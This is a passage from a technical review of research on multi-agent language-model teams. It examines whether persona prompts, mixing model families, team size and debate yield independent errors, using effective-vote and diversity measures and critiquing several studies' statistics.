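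Yang and colleagues built four kinds of team from three small open models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B). In the first, every agent ran the same model with the same default prompt. In the second, the agents shared a model but each had its own persona, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician. The third mixed the three models without personas, and the fourth mixed both models and personas. Teams had 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 agents, which either voted once or debated for four rounds before answering.

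All teams answered questions from seven benchmarks: GSM8K (school arithmetic), ARC (science), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), Formal Logic, Pro Medicine, HellaSwag (common sense), and WinoGrande (also common sense).

| Team | Agents needed to match 16 identical copies, voting | Peak accuracy, voting | Agents needed, debate | Peak accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
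| Identical copies | 16 | 65.5% | 16 | 65.5% |
| Persona-prompted copies | 8 | 66.0% | 12 | 66.1% |
| Mixed models | 4 | 71.5% | 4 | 71.3% |
| Mixed models with personas | 2 | 76.9% | 2 | 77.4% |

These averages are approximate. The paper's separate results for each benchmark give 73.7% for sixteen mixed agents without personas, which is above the supposed peak of 71.5%. The order of the four kinds of team is probably right, but a half-point difference, such as the one from adding personas alone, is too small to mean much.

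Teams of identical agents stopped improving at about four agents, so the other twelve in a team of sixteen contributed almost nothing. This also makes the finding that two agents can match sixteen less impressive, because any team that started out slightly more accurate would have done the same.

A vote between two agents can't benefit from independent errors, because there is no majority when they disagree. If a coin toss settles ties, the team is right whenever both agents are right and half the time when only one is. Its accuracy is therefore the average of the two agents' accuracies, however much their errors overlap. For example, two agents that are right on 60% and 70% of items score 65% together. If the first agent's answer always wins ties, the team is as accurate as that agent.

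So unless the tie-breaking rule favours correct answers, the two-agent voting result must come from more accurate agents. The persona prompts may have improved individual answers. A team of two also can't include all three models, so it may have left out a weak one. This argument doesn't apply to debate, where one agent can persuade the other, or to larger teams.

### More varied text without more accuracy

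Yang and colleagues measured the variety of each team's written reasoning with K*, the order-1 Vendi score of its embeddings. The voting results on ARC show that K* can correspond poorly to accuracy.

| Team | Accuracy | K* | K* of correct agents | K* of wrong agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 81.3% | 1.201 | 1.183 | 1.173 |
| Persona-prompted copies | 81.5% | 1.349 | 1.318 | 1.222 |
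| Mixed models | 83.8% | 1.245 | 1.223 | 1.161 |
| Mixed models with personas | 87.5% | 1.521 | 1.484 | 1.297 |

Personas raised K* by 0.149 and accuracy by 0.2 points, while mixing models raised K* by 0.044 and accuracy by 2.5 points. Someone choosing between the two by K* would have picked personas and missed most of the accuracy gain. Under debate, personas raised K* by 0.152 while accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

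A likely reason is that a persona changes the wording of an explanation. A "mathematician" and a "logician" running on the same weights may use different vocabulary, which changes the embeddings of their explanations, and still choose the same wrong answer. Two different models can write nearly identical textbook explanations but get different questions wrong. This fits Tieman and Markou's finding that, among different models, differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the compression measure was held constant.

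The ARC results measure accuracy, so they don't prove that mixed models made more independent errors. The figures for identical and persona-prompted copies are averages over three single-model teams, and a mixed team can beat that average simply because its stronger members win more of the votes.

Yang and colleagues tried to separate useful variety from noise by computing K* separately for correct and wrong agents. They argue that if correct agents reach the answer by many routes, the answer has support from several independent sources. High-accuracy teams tended to have a higher K* among correct agents than among wrong ones.

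On ARC, though, separating the K* of correct and wrong agents doesn't explain why the mixed-model teams were more accurate than the persona teams. Personas raised the K* of correct agents by 0.135, compared with 0.040 for mixing models, and also produced a higher ratio of correct to wrong K*.

The split measure also depends on accuracy, because K* tends to rise with the number of texts. Suppose sixteen agents write explanations, and every pair of explanations has a cosine similarity of 0.95. If twelve agents are right and four are wrong, K* is 1.34 for the correct group and 1.22 for the wrong group, although the explanations are equally similar in both. A team that is usually right will therefore tend to have a higher K* among its correct members than among its wrong ones, even if the correct members' reasoning is no more varied.

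This weakens the paper's main statistical evidence. The number of agents and the type of team explained only 6% of the variation in accuracy. Adding K* raised this to 21%, and using the K* of correct agents instead raised it to 39%. Some of that last increase probably reflects how many agents were correct. The regression also did not control for the benchmark, so some of the variation attributed to K* may come from differences in benchmark difficulty.

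### Three roles, one model

Patel tested a smaller committee of three copies of Qwen2.5-14B with the roles of methodical solver, skeptical verifier and concise expert. Each copy wrote up to 128 tokens of reasoning on 100 arithmetic problems from GSM8K. Their texts were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.888 and an effective rank of 2.17 out of 3.

Patel calls this "representational collapse", but the experiment has no committee without role prompts, so we can't tell whether the roles made the texts more varied than ordinary repeated samples. The short length limit could also make the texts look more alike, if much of each one restates the problem.

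Patel then gave more voting weight to agents whose texts were less like the others'. Before the final vote, each agent also saw extracts from the others' reasoning. This committee scored 87%, compared with 84% for a majority of five repeated samples and 82% for a single answer. In a second run with the same settings, the scores were 85%, 85% and 79%. Scores changed by up to three points between runs, so the experiment doesn't show that the weighting helped.

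One variant adjusted the embeddings until they were perpendicular, which raised the effective rank to 3. It scored 83% in the first run and 84% in the second. The adjustment did not change the reasoning that the embeddings represented.

### Mixtures and their strongest members

A fair test of mixing models compares the mixture with both its best member and its average member. Yang and colleagues' Formal Logic results allow both comparisons because they list each model separately. The table averages the voting results over the five team sizes. "Best single model" means whichever model did best at each size.

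| Prompts | Average of the single-model teams | Best single model | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 40.8% | 44.1% | 47.8% |
| Persona prompts | 46.6% | 52.1% | 53.7% |

With or without personas, the mixture beats the average single-model team by about seven points. Its lead over the best single model is roughly half that without personas. With personas, the lead is only 1.6 points, or two questions out of 126, and the best single model beats the mixture at two of the five team sizes. This comparison slightly favours the single models, because nobody could have known in advance which would do best at each size. Even so, much of the apparent benefit of diversity comes from adding stronger members.

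Yang and colleagues report a much larger advantage for the mixed team after debate, 14.3 points over the best single model with eight agents. But debate badly hurt some of the single-model teams. Eight Llama copies with personas scored 52.4% by voting and 35.7% after debating. The mixed team scored 53.2% after debate, 0.8 points above the Llama copies' voting score.

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case against mixing models. In a mixture of agents, several models each draft an answer, and another model, the aggregator, reads the drafts and writes the final answer. Li and colleagues compared this with Self-MoA, in which all the drafts are repeated samples from the single best model.

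On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares answers to everyday instructions with reference answers, an aggregator scored 59.1 when it combined answers from six different models and 65.7 when it combined six samples from the strongest of them. Both scores beat the 53.1 that the strongest model got with a single answer. The six models' own scores averaged 37.3 and went as low as 25.4, so mixing models gave the aggregator more varied but much weaker drafts.

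Li and colleagues tested over 70 combinations of models and temperatures on each of three benchmarks to separate the effects of quality and diversity. They measured quality by the average accuracy of the models in each combination and diversity by the Vendi score of their drafts. An increase of one standard deviation in quality was associated with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points in the final answers, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 points for diversity. Diversity helped when quality stayed the same, but adding weak models to increase diversity could easily lower the score overall.

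Results for models of similar strength are closer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B each scored about 66% alone on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. A mixture of three drafts from each scored 70.7%, between the 69.0% for six Qwen drafts and the 71.3% for six Llama drafts. In another test, an aggregator combined 30 Qwen drafts. Adding Llama raised accuracy by about two points, while adding a coding model that was five points weaker on this test lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

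Self-MoA depends on knowing which model is best. When Li and colleagues combined three benchmarks that each favoured a different model, repeated samples from the best all-round model scored 59.7%. Two of the 13 mixtures scored slightly higher, at 59.9% and 60.0%. Using the best model for each benchmark scored 62.7%, but that requires knowing the type of question in advance. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and a mixture of today's leading models may contain fewer weak members.

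In *Balancing Act*, Abdulaal, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of removing unusual drafts depends on the task. When they removed the two drafts that differed most in meaning from the rest of a six-model mixture, accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 55.2% to 56.4%, but the AlpacaEval score fell from 59.5 to 58.7. The differences are small, and the filter may have helped on MATH mostly by removing bad answers from weak models. Still, an unusual draft seems more useful for open-ended instructions than for problems with one correct answer.

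### When personas help

Personas helped single-model teams little on average, but their effect varied widely between tasks and models. On Formal Logic, they raised voting accuracy by 7.8 points for Qwen teams, 8.7 for Llama teams and only 0.8 for Mistral teams, averaged over the five team sizes.

Personas helped more consistently in teams that mixed models. When teams voted, adding personas to a mixed team raised accuracy in all 35 combinations of benchmark and team size, by 0.4 to 15.1 points. On ARC, using personas and mixed models together added 6.1 points, more than twice the sum of their separate effects. Yang and colleagues attribute such gains to complementary evidence.

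Better individual answers could explain part of the gain. Personas raised HellaSwag accuracy by 11.4 points in a mixed team of two, where greater independence between the agents can't make their vote more accurate. It is unclear why personas would improve individual answers so much in mixed teams but so little in single-model teams.

Personas can raise accuracy for reasons other than diversity, as probably happened in an additional test with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. On Formal Logic, two copies with default prompts scored 0% by voting, and two copies with personas scored 35.7%. Random guessing on these four-option questions would score about 25%, so a shortage of diversity can't explain a score of 0%. The copies with default prompts probably didn't give their answers in a form the scoring program could read, and the persona prompts happened to fix this.

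Yang and colleagues compared varied personas only with a default prompt, so the benefit could have come from the variety of personas or from the wording of the prompt. A better control would give every copy the same persona. If five copies of the "careful logician" did as well as five copies with different personas, the benefit would come from the wording.

### Error correlation under persona prompts

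A more direct test of independence is whether agents with different personas make different mistakes. Ji (2026) measured this in *More Debate, Same Evidence* by having three copies of GPT-5.5 judge whether a text supported a claim, using 1,950 examples from six benchmarks. A skeptic looked for contradictions and gaps, an advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and a domain expert checked that the evidence covered every part of the claim.

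The error correlation (phi) was 0.52 between skeptic and advocate, 0.65 between skeptic and expert, and 0.86 between advocate and expert. By Kish's formula, the three agents supplied 1.28 effective votes, with a range of 1.07 to 1.44 across the six benchmarks. The copies read one another's arguments before giving their final verdicts, so discussion may have raised some of these correlations.

On the benchmark with 1.07 effective votes, each claim combined four smaller claims and counted as supported only if all four were. The panel accepted only 4% of the supported claims. Agents that reject nearly every claim will make the same errors on the ones they should have accepted.

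The roles made the most difference on WiCE, a set of Wikipedia claims, where the skeptic's and advocate's errors had a correlation (phi) of 0.29. The two could have read the evidence identically and still had a low correlation, because if a skeptic rejects borderline claims and an advocate accepts them, exactly one of them is wrong on each claim. The expert then casts the deciding vote, and its errors on WiCE had a correlation of 0.93 with the advocate's.

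Ji also rewrote the persona prompts in seven ways and tested them on 120 further examples. The original prompts scored 53.3% and the best rewrite 59.2%. Every version failed on the 49 examples that the best rewrite missed, so combining the seven rewrites would not have improved on the best one. The original panel had abstained on the seven examples that the best rewrite gained, and Ji counted abstentions as errors.

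Story interpretation should suit personas better, since people with different backgrounds can reasonably read a story differently. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) gave three models 31 personas each and asked them which of two stories was more like a third. Eighteen of the personas were "practitioners", such as a literary critic or a psychoanalyst, and thirteen lay people, such as a taxi driver or a nurse.

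Practitioners' errors had an average correlation of 0.388, compared with 0.461 for lay people. Groups of thirteen would supply 2.3 and 2.0 effective votes, respectively. Practitioners were slightly less accurate individually, but in groups of thirteen their majority was right on 75.8% of the 200 development items, compared with 75.3% for the lay majority, a difference of one item. The correlations resemble the 0.39 that Kohli found among nine different models, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Upravitelev and colleagues also seem to have combined several responses into one answer per persona before computing the correlations, because the accuracy in that analysis is about five points higher than that of single responses.

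Voting among the 31 personas raised accuracy over single answers from about 69% to 74.3% for Qwen, from 72% to 74.5% for Gemma and from 57% to 60.8% for gpt-oss. Voting among all 93 combinations of persona and model reached 75.8%. These results don't show how much the personas contributed, because they don't include a vote among 31 ordinary repeated samples for comparison.

Random variation was large. Upravitelev and colleagues asked each persona every question ten times. A persona gave its own most common answer only 72% of the time on gpt-oss, compared with 83% on Qwen and 92% on Gemma. In ten tosses of a fair coin, the more common side comes up 62% of the time on average. Much of the disagreement among gpt-oss personas in a single round must therefore be noise that would also appear between two copies of the same persona.

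To reduce this noise, the researchers took each persona's majority answer over the ten runs and computed Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Among personas on the same model, alpha was 0.73 for Qwen, 0.72 for Gemma and 0.49 for gpt-oss. Across all 93 combinations of persona and model it fell to 0.42, so changing the model as well as the persona added disagreement. Human annotators had an alpha of 0.33, although the items were deliberately difficult.

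The e-commerce study *SynthAVE* (2026) roughly compares the effect of new prompts with that of new models, using 21 judges, each a model paired with a prompt. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Together, the 21 judges supplied about 2.6 effective votes. If every pair of judges had the within-family correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would supply only 1.9 effective votes, compared with 2.9 at the cross-family correlation. *SynthAVE* concludes that a new prompt adds little compared with a new family, though judges from one family may differ in more than their prompts.

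### Rotating personas among models

If one model always plays the nurse and another always plays the lawyer, researchers can't separate the effect of the model from that of the persona. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) avoided this problem in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* by rotating personas among models in a simulated social network. They took the personas from accounts on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and measured how many comments each agent's posts attracted. Comment counts reflect differences in behaviour rather than in accuracy.

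In networks with two models, the model explained 10.2% of the variation in comments per post and the persona 8.6%. With four models, the figures were 31.7% and 5.6%. The same persona received 23% fewer comments per post when it ran on Magistral-Small than on gpt-oss-20b.

Personas did affect the text. Using word use alone, a classifier identified the model with 92% accuracy and the persona with 33%. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the classifier had only five models to choose from, while its accuracy on personas was about 14 times the chance rate.

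The size of the model effect also depended on which models were present. The four-model networks included both the most popular model, gpt-oss, and the least popular, Magistral, which makes a large model effect more likely. Among two-model networks without GLM-4, the persona explained 13.3% of the variation and the model 2.3%.

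## Experiments with teams of up to thirty agents, before and after discussion

Yang and colleagues' teams had at most sixteen agents, and their accuracy figures could not show how much error the members shared. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured shared error in two studies of teams of up to thirty agents, before and after the members read each other's answers. In the more recent study, from November 2026, they used numerical estimates, which let them split each error into a part that all copies share and a part specific to one answer.

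### Thirty estimates from one model

A Fermi problem asks for a quantity that nobody can look up, such as how much coffee the participants at a conference drank. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave 529 of these problems to 15 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and each team consisted of 2 to 30 copies of the same model. The copies received the same prompt and gave a first answer before any contact with each other. This produced 2.51 million answers, or about 350 per problem for most models. A team's estimate was the average of its members' estimates on a scale of orders of magnitude.

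The individual answers were poor. Depending on the model, 12% to 34% were within a factor of about three (half an order of magnitude) of the truth, and 30% to 63% were off by a factor of more than a hundred. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. This tendency explained only about 17% of the variance in item-level errors, so most of that variance was specific to the problem.

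In the median model, item-level errors made up 90.6% of the variance in errors over the whole set. That share is also the correlation between two copies' errors, so by Kish's formula thirty copies are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.10 independent agents. Adding more copies would barely increase this number, because its limit is 1/0.906, which also rounds to 1.10.

In the median model, the average size of the error, with errors capped at five orders of magnitude, was only 1.7% smaller for thirty copies than for one. The largest reduction in any model was 5.4%. This is less than expected from the effective number, since 1.10 agents should have about 9% less variance than one. The difference arises because the effective number is based on squared errors, and the copies' answers to a problem usually lie on the same side of the truth. If one estimate is two orders of magnitude too high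 and another is four too high, their average is three too high, which is the same as the average of the two errors. The mean squared error, however, falls from 10 to 9.

Fortuna and Bertalanič simulated teams without a shared error by keeping the size of each answer's error but making the answer equally likely to be too high or too low. Thirty such answers reduced the error by 74% to 79%. The researchers also drew teams at random from all of a model's answers to the same problem, and these had almost the same error as the real teams. The real teams therefore fell short of the simulated reduction because the model was wrong about the problem, not because of any further dependence between teammates.

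The item-level share varies with the task. It was 88.7% on 500 problems from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, and 76% on 15 questions about the number of objects in a container. On the container questions, it was only 19% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Thirty copies of that model were equivalent to 4.5 independent agents and reduced the error by 22%, though fifteen questions are too few for a precise estimate.

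The prompts may also have affected the result. Fortuna and Bertalanič had the models give the final number before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not change the number, and they switched off the models' thinking modes. Working through a problem first might have reduced the item-level error or made the copies' answers more varied. They tested neither possibility, and they didn't test the leading companies' strongest models.

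### Attempts to reduce the shared error

Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 did not help teams of ten in the four models tested. The typical spread within a team rose from 0.10 to 0.44 orders of magnitude, but the team's error changed by at most about 1%. The variance of the item-level errors fell by about 4%, but the extra random variation roughly cancelled this benefit.

Giving each agent a different method was more promising. Fortuna and Bertalanič wrote five solution templates and distributed them among five different models. The methods were a chain of factors, a comparison with a familiar quantity, the midpoint between a lower and an upper bound, working backwards from the units, and using only quantities the agent could defend. The team's error fell by 4.6% and the variance of its item-level errors fell by 10%.

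This improvement could still be due to chance. It appeared with one of six prompt changes tested, and correcting for the number of tests raised the p-value from 0.022 to 0.089. It also isn't clear that variety was responsible. Every agent in the comparison team used the standard template, the chain of factors, but no team used any of the other four templates throughout, so one of those might have been better than the standard one.

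In another of the six changes, noise raised the effective number. The prompt told agents to list the factors and leave the multiplication to a calculator. The correlation between answers fell from 0.56 to 0.19, which raises the ceiling from 1.8 to 5.2 effective agents, but the team's error grew by 0.54 orders of magnitude. The cap on extreme errors probably exaggerates the fall in correlation. Still, someone choosing by correlation alone would have picked this prompt, the worst of the three described here.

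Mixing models produced the most consistent gain. Fortuna and Bertalanič combined recorded answers from two to five of the 15 models into teams of five, which gives 4,928 possible mixtures. Of these, 99.8% beat the average of their members' own single-model teams, and the median improvement was 6.3%. Five copies of one model improved on a single copy by about a quarter as much.

This gain is of little use to a buyer who knows which model is best. Only 4% of the mixtures had a lower error than a team made up entirely of their best model, and none was significantly better than a team of gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate model. When Fortuna and Bertalanič took the median of the answers instead of the average, one mixture was significantly better, which is unsurprising with thousands of comparisons. Even a mixture of the five models closest in accuracy beat its best member by a margin that could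 be due to chance.

Among mixtures of five models, a team's error correlated at 0.98 with its members' average error, but at only −0.10 with the average correlation between their errors. One reason is that the models differed far more in accuracy than in how closely their errors were correlated. Their average errors ranged from 1.69 to 2.87 orders of magnitude, while the average correlation between two models' item-level errors was 0.833 within a family and 0.825 across families, so few pairs were unusually independent.

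The direction of the errors matters too. Fortuna and Bertalanič divided the problems into five ranges by the size of the true answer, and in four of those ranges all 15 models tended to err in the same direction. When all the members err in the same direction, the error of their average equals the average of their errors, whatever the correlation. The figure of 0.98 therefore doesn't show that overlap is unimportant in general. Overlap would matter more among equally accurate models whose errors went in different directions.

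In the same data, single answers from two different models had an error correlation of 0.59. By this estimate, thirty agents that each run on a different model would be equivalent to 1.65 independent agents, compared with 1.10 for thirty copies of one model.

The other remedies that helped did not make the agents more different from one another. Skipping one of the 28 layers in a small model reduced the error by about 11%, but Fortuna and Bertalanič tried this on only one model and 150 problems. They also used problems with known answers to learn a simple correction for each model's estimates. With the correction, the error of a team of thirty was 4.3% below that of a single uncorrected agent, compared with 1.5% without it. The correction removed the overall bias but barely changed the variance of the item-level errors.

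### How the effective number grows with the team

In June 2026, the same two researchers had asked how quickly the effective number rises as a team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, named the pattern after Maximilien Ringelmann, whose 1913 data showed that people pulling a rope each contribute less in a larger group. Their formula is Kish's formula with a correlation that can shrink as the team grows. If the correlation in a team of N agents is c/N^β, then

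N_eff = N / (1 + c(N − 1)/N^β)

When β is 0, the correlation is always c and the effective number can't exceed 1/c. When β is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, but more and more slowly. With β = 0.25, a large team has to become sixteen times as large to double its effective number. When β is 1 or more, the effective number eventually grows in proportion to the team.

In the main experiments, teams of up to thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered hard multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Hard), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and arithmetic problems with free-form numerical answers (GSM-Hard). Each copy first answered alone, then revised its answer twice. When revising, it read all the other copies' answers in the debate condition, only its own previous answer in the self-correction condition, and answers to unrelated questions in the third condition.

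The next table gives the results for thirty copies. Effective outputs are based on how the answers divide among the options, and for the first answers they come from the fitted formula. Effective votes come from applying Kish's formula to the reported correlations between copies in whether they are right or wrong.

| Task | Condition | c | β | Effective outputs | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
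| MMLU-Hard | First answers | 0.93 | 0 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| | Debate | 0.85 | 0 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| | Self-correction | 0.84 | 0.01 | 1.21 | 1.15 |
| | Irrelevant text | 0.65 | 0 | 1.37 | 1.25 |
| GPQA | First answers | 0.86 | 0 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| | Debate | 0.81 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| | Self-correction | 0.78 | 0.01 | 1.29 | 1.19 |
| | Irrelevant text | 0.53 | 0 | 1.76 | 1.49 |
| GSM-Hard | First answers | 0.43 | 0.25 | 4.7 | Not reported |
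| | Debate | 0.57 | 0.01 | 1.79 | 1.10 |
| | Self-correction | 0.34 | 0.25 | 6.10 | 1.43 |
| | Irrelevant text | 0.33 | 0.27 | 6.44 | 1.39 |

The number of effective outputs kept growing with team size only on the arithmetic problems without debate. There, thirty copies that revised alone gave about six effective answers but only 1.4 effective votes. Wrong numerical answers can differ in many ways, so each new one adds to the variety of outputs even if all the copies fail on the same problems. The correctness results had a fixed ceiling (β near 0) in every condition on all three tasks.

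Bertalanič and Fortuna report that the formula fits nearly perfectly in 44 combinations of model, task and condition. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they fitted the effective number divided by the team size, N. If the effective number hardly changes as teams grow, that ratio falls roughly as 1/N, and any formula with this shape will fit well. A better test is to fit the formula to teams of two, three and five and predict the results for teams of seven to thirty. For Qwen2.5-7B, these predictions were off by an average of 5.5%, compared with 8.3% for the ordinary Kish formula with a constant correlation.

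The formula did much worse on mixed-model teams, where the average prediction error was 27%. These teams had equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents, and they debated before giving their final answers.

| Task | Ceiling, Qwen only | Ceiling, mixed | Effective outputs of 30, Qwen only | Effective outputs of 30, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.18 | 1.86 | 1.12 | 1.34 |
| GPQA | 1.24 | 1.80 | 1.15 | 1.27 |
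| GSM-Hard | 1.74 | 2.85 | 1.79 | 2.25 |

The fitted ceilings suggest that mixing three families adds 0.5 to 1 agent. The observed gains were only 0.1 to 0.5, even though a team of thirty should already be close to its ceiling. Mixed teams were also not reliably more accurate than thirty Qwen copies. They scored 44.5% against 57.9% on MMLU-Hard, 30.3% against 31.8% on GPQA, and 32.0% against 26.4% on GSM-Hard. These accuracies are only roughly comparable, because the mixed teams answered just 200 items per task.

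### Agreement between answers and shared mistakes

The main measure in the team-size study is 2 raised to the entropy of a team's answers (the order-1 Hill number). Like the vote counts of Hirsch and colleagues, it treats agreement on the correct answer as dependence, so a team that is unanimously right scores 1.

The effect is large even when agents sometimes err. Suppose thirty agents are each right on 95% of yes-or-no items and make their errors independently. They would supply thirty effective votes but have only about 1.2 effective outputs, because nearly all of them are right on most items. Thirty Qwen copies had about the same number of effective outputs on MMLU-Hard after self-correction, although they supplied only 1.15 effective votes.

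Bertalanič and Fortuna also report what they call a correlation between answers, but its formula reduces to the share of pairs that give the same answer. It does not correct for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. In the example, 90.5% of pairs agree. Using this figure in Kish's formula in place of an error correlation gives 1.10 agents instead of thirty.

This weakens their conclusion that stronger models need fewer debating agents. Five copies of Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, which alone answered 87% of MMLU-Hard items correctly, had only 1.02 effective outputs after debate. But five completely independent agents with that accuracy would score only about 1.23 by the agreement formula, so high accuracy accounts for much of the low score, though not all of it. The researchers didn't run teams of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 97% alone, because they expected such teams to be worth little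 more than one agent. By the same formula, thirty copies would score about 1.06 even if their errors were independent.

The correctness results avoid this problem and still show very few independent agents. Before any discussion, the correlation between two Qwen copies' correctness on MMLU-Hard items was 0.957. Most of the apparent redundancy in these teams is therefore real, although the main measure could not have shown this.

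Bertalanič and Fortuna's fits also contradict their account of teams that never communicate. They write that "Independent sampling has ρ=0 by construction", which would make thirty samples worth thirty agents, and that communication creates the correlation. But the copies gave their first answers without contact, and the fits to those answers have c values of 0.93, 0.86 and 0.43. On MMLU-Hard, this makes thirty samples worth 1.07 agents before any discussion.

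Both can be true, because repeated samples are independent given the item but strongly correlated across a set of items. Anyone who planned on zero correlation before discussion would mistake the copies' initial redundancy for an effect of the discussion.

### What discussion changes

On MMLU-Hard, debate slightly lowered the correlation between two copies being right, from 0.957 to 0.916, so the effective votes of thirty copies rose from 1.04 to 1.09. Yet debate evidently made the copies' answers to a given item dependent on each other. Bertalanič and Fortuna recalculated the correlation with each item's first-round accuracy held constant, which should give about zero for independent samples. It was 0.74 after debate, 0.33 after self-correction and 0.04 after irrelevant text. The calculation also picks up any change in an item's average accuracy, so influence between copies may not account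 for the whole 0.74. The total correlation hardly changed because it was already close to 1.

Teams whose copies start out more independent can lose more of that independence through discussion. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran teams of three copies at temperature 1 on questions about knowledge, ethics and safety, using three models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. As a control, copies revised their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's. After three rounds, debating teams had 1.07 effective votes with each of the three models (a correlation of 0.90), compared with 1.27 to 1.62 for copies revising alone (correlations of 0.68 to 0.43).

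On questions where the copies' first answers differed, twelve rounds of debate left 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when copies revised their answers alone. Using only these questions makes the copies look more independent than they usually are, because it leaves out the questions they all got right or all got wrong. The large gap between debate and revising alone is still informative, because both conditions used the same questions.

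Accuracy changed much less. On non-numerical questions with an answer key, where every copy gave a readable answer, three rounds of debate raised the majority vote's accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points over a vote on the first answers. The smallest of these gains could be due to chance. Teams that debated were unanimously wrong 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than teams whose copies revised their answers alone. When a team started out split two to one and later became unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

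Copying can sharply reduce effective votes without changing individual accuracy. In a simple model from *PACE* (2026), each agent in each round either keeps its answer or, with some fixed probability, copies the answer of another agent chosen at random. Suppose three agents are independent on an item, each is right with probability 0.7, and the chance of copying is one half. Their correlation is 0.31 after one round of copying and 0.53 after two, so their effective votes fall from 3 to 1.85 and then 1.46, reaching 1.02 after ten rounds. Each agent is still right with probability 0.7, because an answer copied from a random agent is also right with that probability. But the accuracy of the majority falls from 78.4% towards 70%, because the team ends up with one agent's answer.

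*Debate or Vote* (2025) contains a similar result for agents that update their beliefs after reading their peers' answers. In the paper's model of these agents, an agent's expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from round to round, and voting accounts for most of the benefit of a team. Since a vote among copies of one model gains little, debate can't reduce that gain by much.

Real agents do somewhat better than random copiers. In teams of ten Qwen copies on MMLU-Hard, wrong copies switched to a correct majority's answer 89% of the time, while correct copies switched to a wrong majority's answer 60% of the time. On GSM-Hard, the figures were 79% and 24%. Debate can therefore correct individual mistakes, but it also spreads the majority's mistakes, including those that most copies make.

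In the estimation study, Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of five copies read each other's answers and revise their own twice. The typical spread within a team fell by 93%, and in 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies gave the same number on at least half of the problems. The variance of the item-level errors fell by only 0.9% in the median model. Averaging five answers reduced the error by 1.3% compared with a single answer. Debate brought the total reduction to 2.1%, but required generating fifteen answers instead of one.

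Most of this small gain probably came from answering a second time. In a repeat of the experiment, copies that revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much as those that debated. The typical spread of their answers roughly doubled, while debate reduced the spread by more than three-quarters. In 22.5% of the single-model teams, a software fault had shown some agents a misread version of a teammate's number, but excluding those teams did not change the results.

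Revising answers also improved accuracy on GSM-Hard. One copy initially got 10.0% of the problems right. After two revisions, a team of thirty scored 26.4% with debate and 28.2% with self-correction. As in the estimation study, the prompt required the answer before the reasoning, which may explain why the first answers were so poor.

Mixed-model teams can converge in the same way. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, asked seven models from different companies whether pieces of code were correct. After one round of debate, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. But simply asking the models to look again, without debate, produced about 80% of the rise in unanimity. A yes-or-no verdict leaves few ways to differ, which may be why a second look brought these models together but spread the numerical estimates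 apart.

| Team | Disagreement before and after discussion | Errors before and after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies, Fermi problems (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | Typical spread: 0.21 to 0.01 orders of magnitude | Standard deviation of item-level errors: 2.64 to 2.64 orders of magnitude |
| Thirty copies, MMLU-Hard (Bertalanič and Fortuna) | Pairs that agree: 97% to 94% | Accuracy: 55.5% (one copy) to 57.9% (team) |
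| Thirty copies, GSM-Hard (Bertalanič and Fortuna) | Pairs that agree: 51% to 78% | Accuracy: 10.0% (one copy) to 26.4% (team) |
| Three Qwen copies (Batra and colleagues) | Unanimous on initially contested questions: 0% to 99% | Majority accuracy on non-numerical questions with a key and readable answers: 88.0% to 89.2% |
| Seven different models (Shu) | Unanimous verdicts: 39.5% to 95.2% | Majority accuracy: 91.8% to 92.4% |

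Discussion removed much of the disagreement between copies, except on MMLU-Hard, where they already agreed on almost everything. Accuracy rose substantially only on GSM-Hard, and copies revising alone did slightly better there.

Losing disagreement is harmful even when accuracy stays the same, because dissent can warn of a mistake. In Shu's experiment, the majority was wrong on 24 of 291 pieces of code before debate, and at least one model dissented on 16 of those. After three rounds of debate, the majority was wrong on 22, and no model dissented on any of them. The true loss of dissent may be larger, because Shu had to drop 309 other pieces of code for which at least one model gave an unreadable answer, and the models had disagreed about those more often.

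## Diversity of opinions and ideas in open-ended answers

The experiments so far mostly used questions with right answers, so researchers could check whether two agents made the same mistakes. But many tasks people give language models have no right answer. A company that asks a thousand copies for product names, or uses them to simulate a focus group, wants many different answers. Researchers can't calculate effective votes for such answers, and the disagreement rate doesn't help either, because two free-form answers almost never match word for word.

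Researchers therefore compare meanings, usually with embeddings, but they first have to decide which pieces of text to compare. Yao uses a language model to extract individual opinions from each answer and compares those, which leaves out polite remarks. This matters most for group discussions, where 40.5% of contributions acknowledged another speaker, compared with 1.5% of separate answers.

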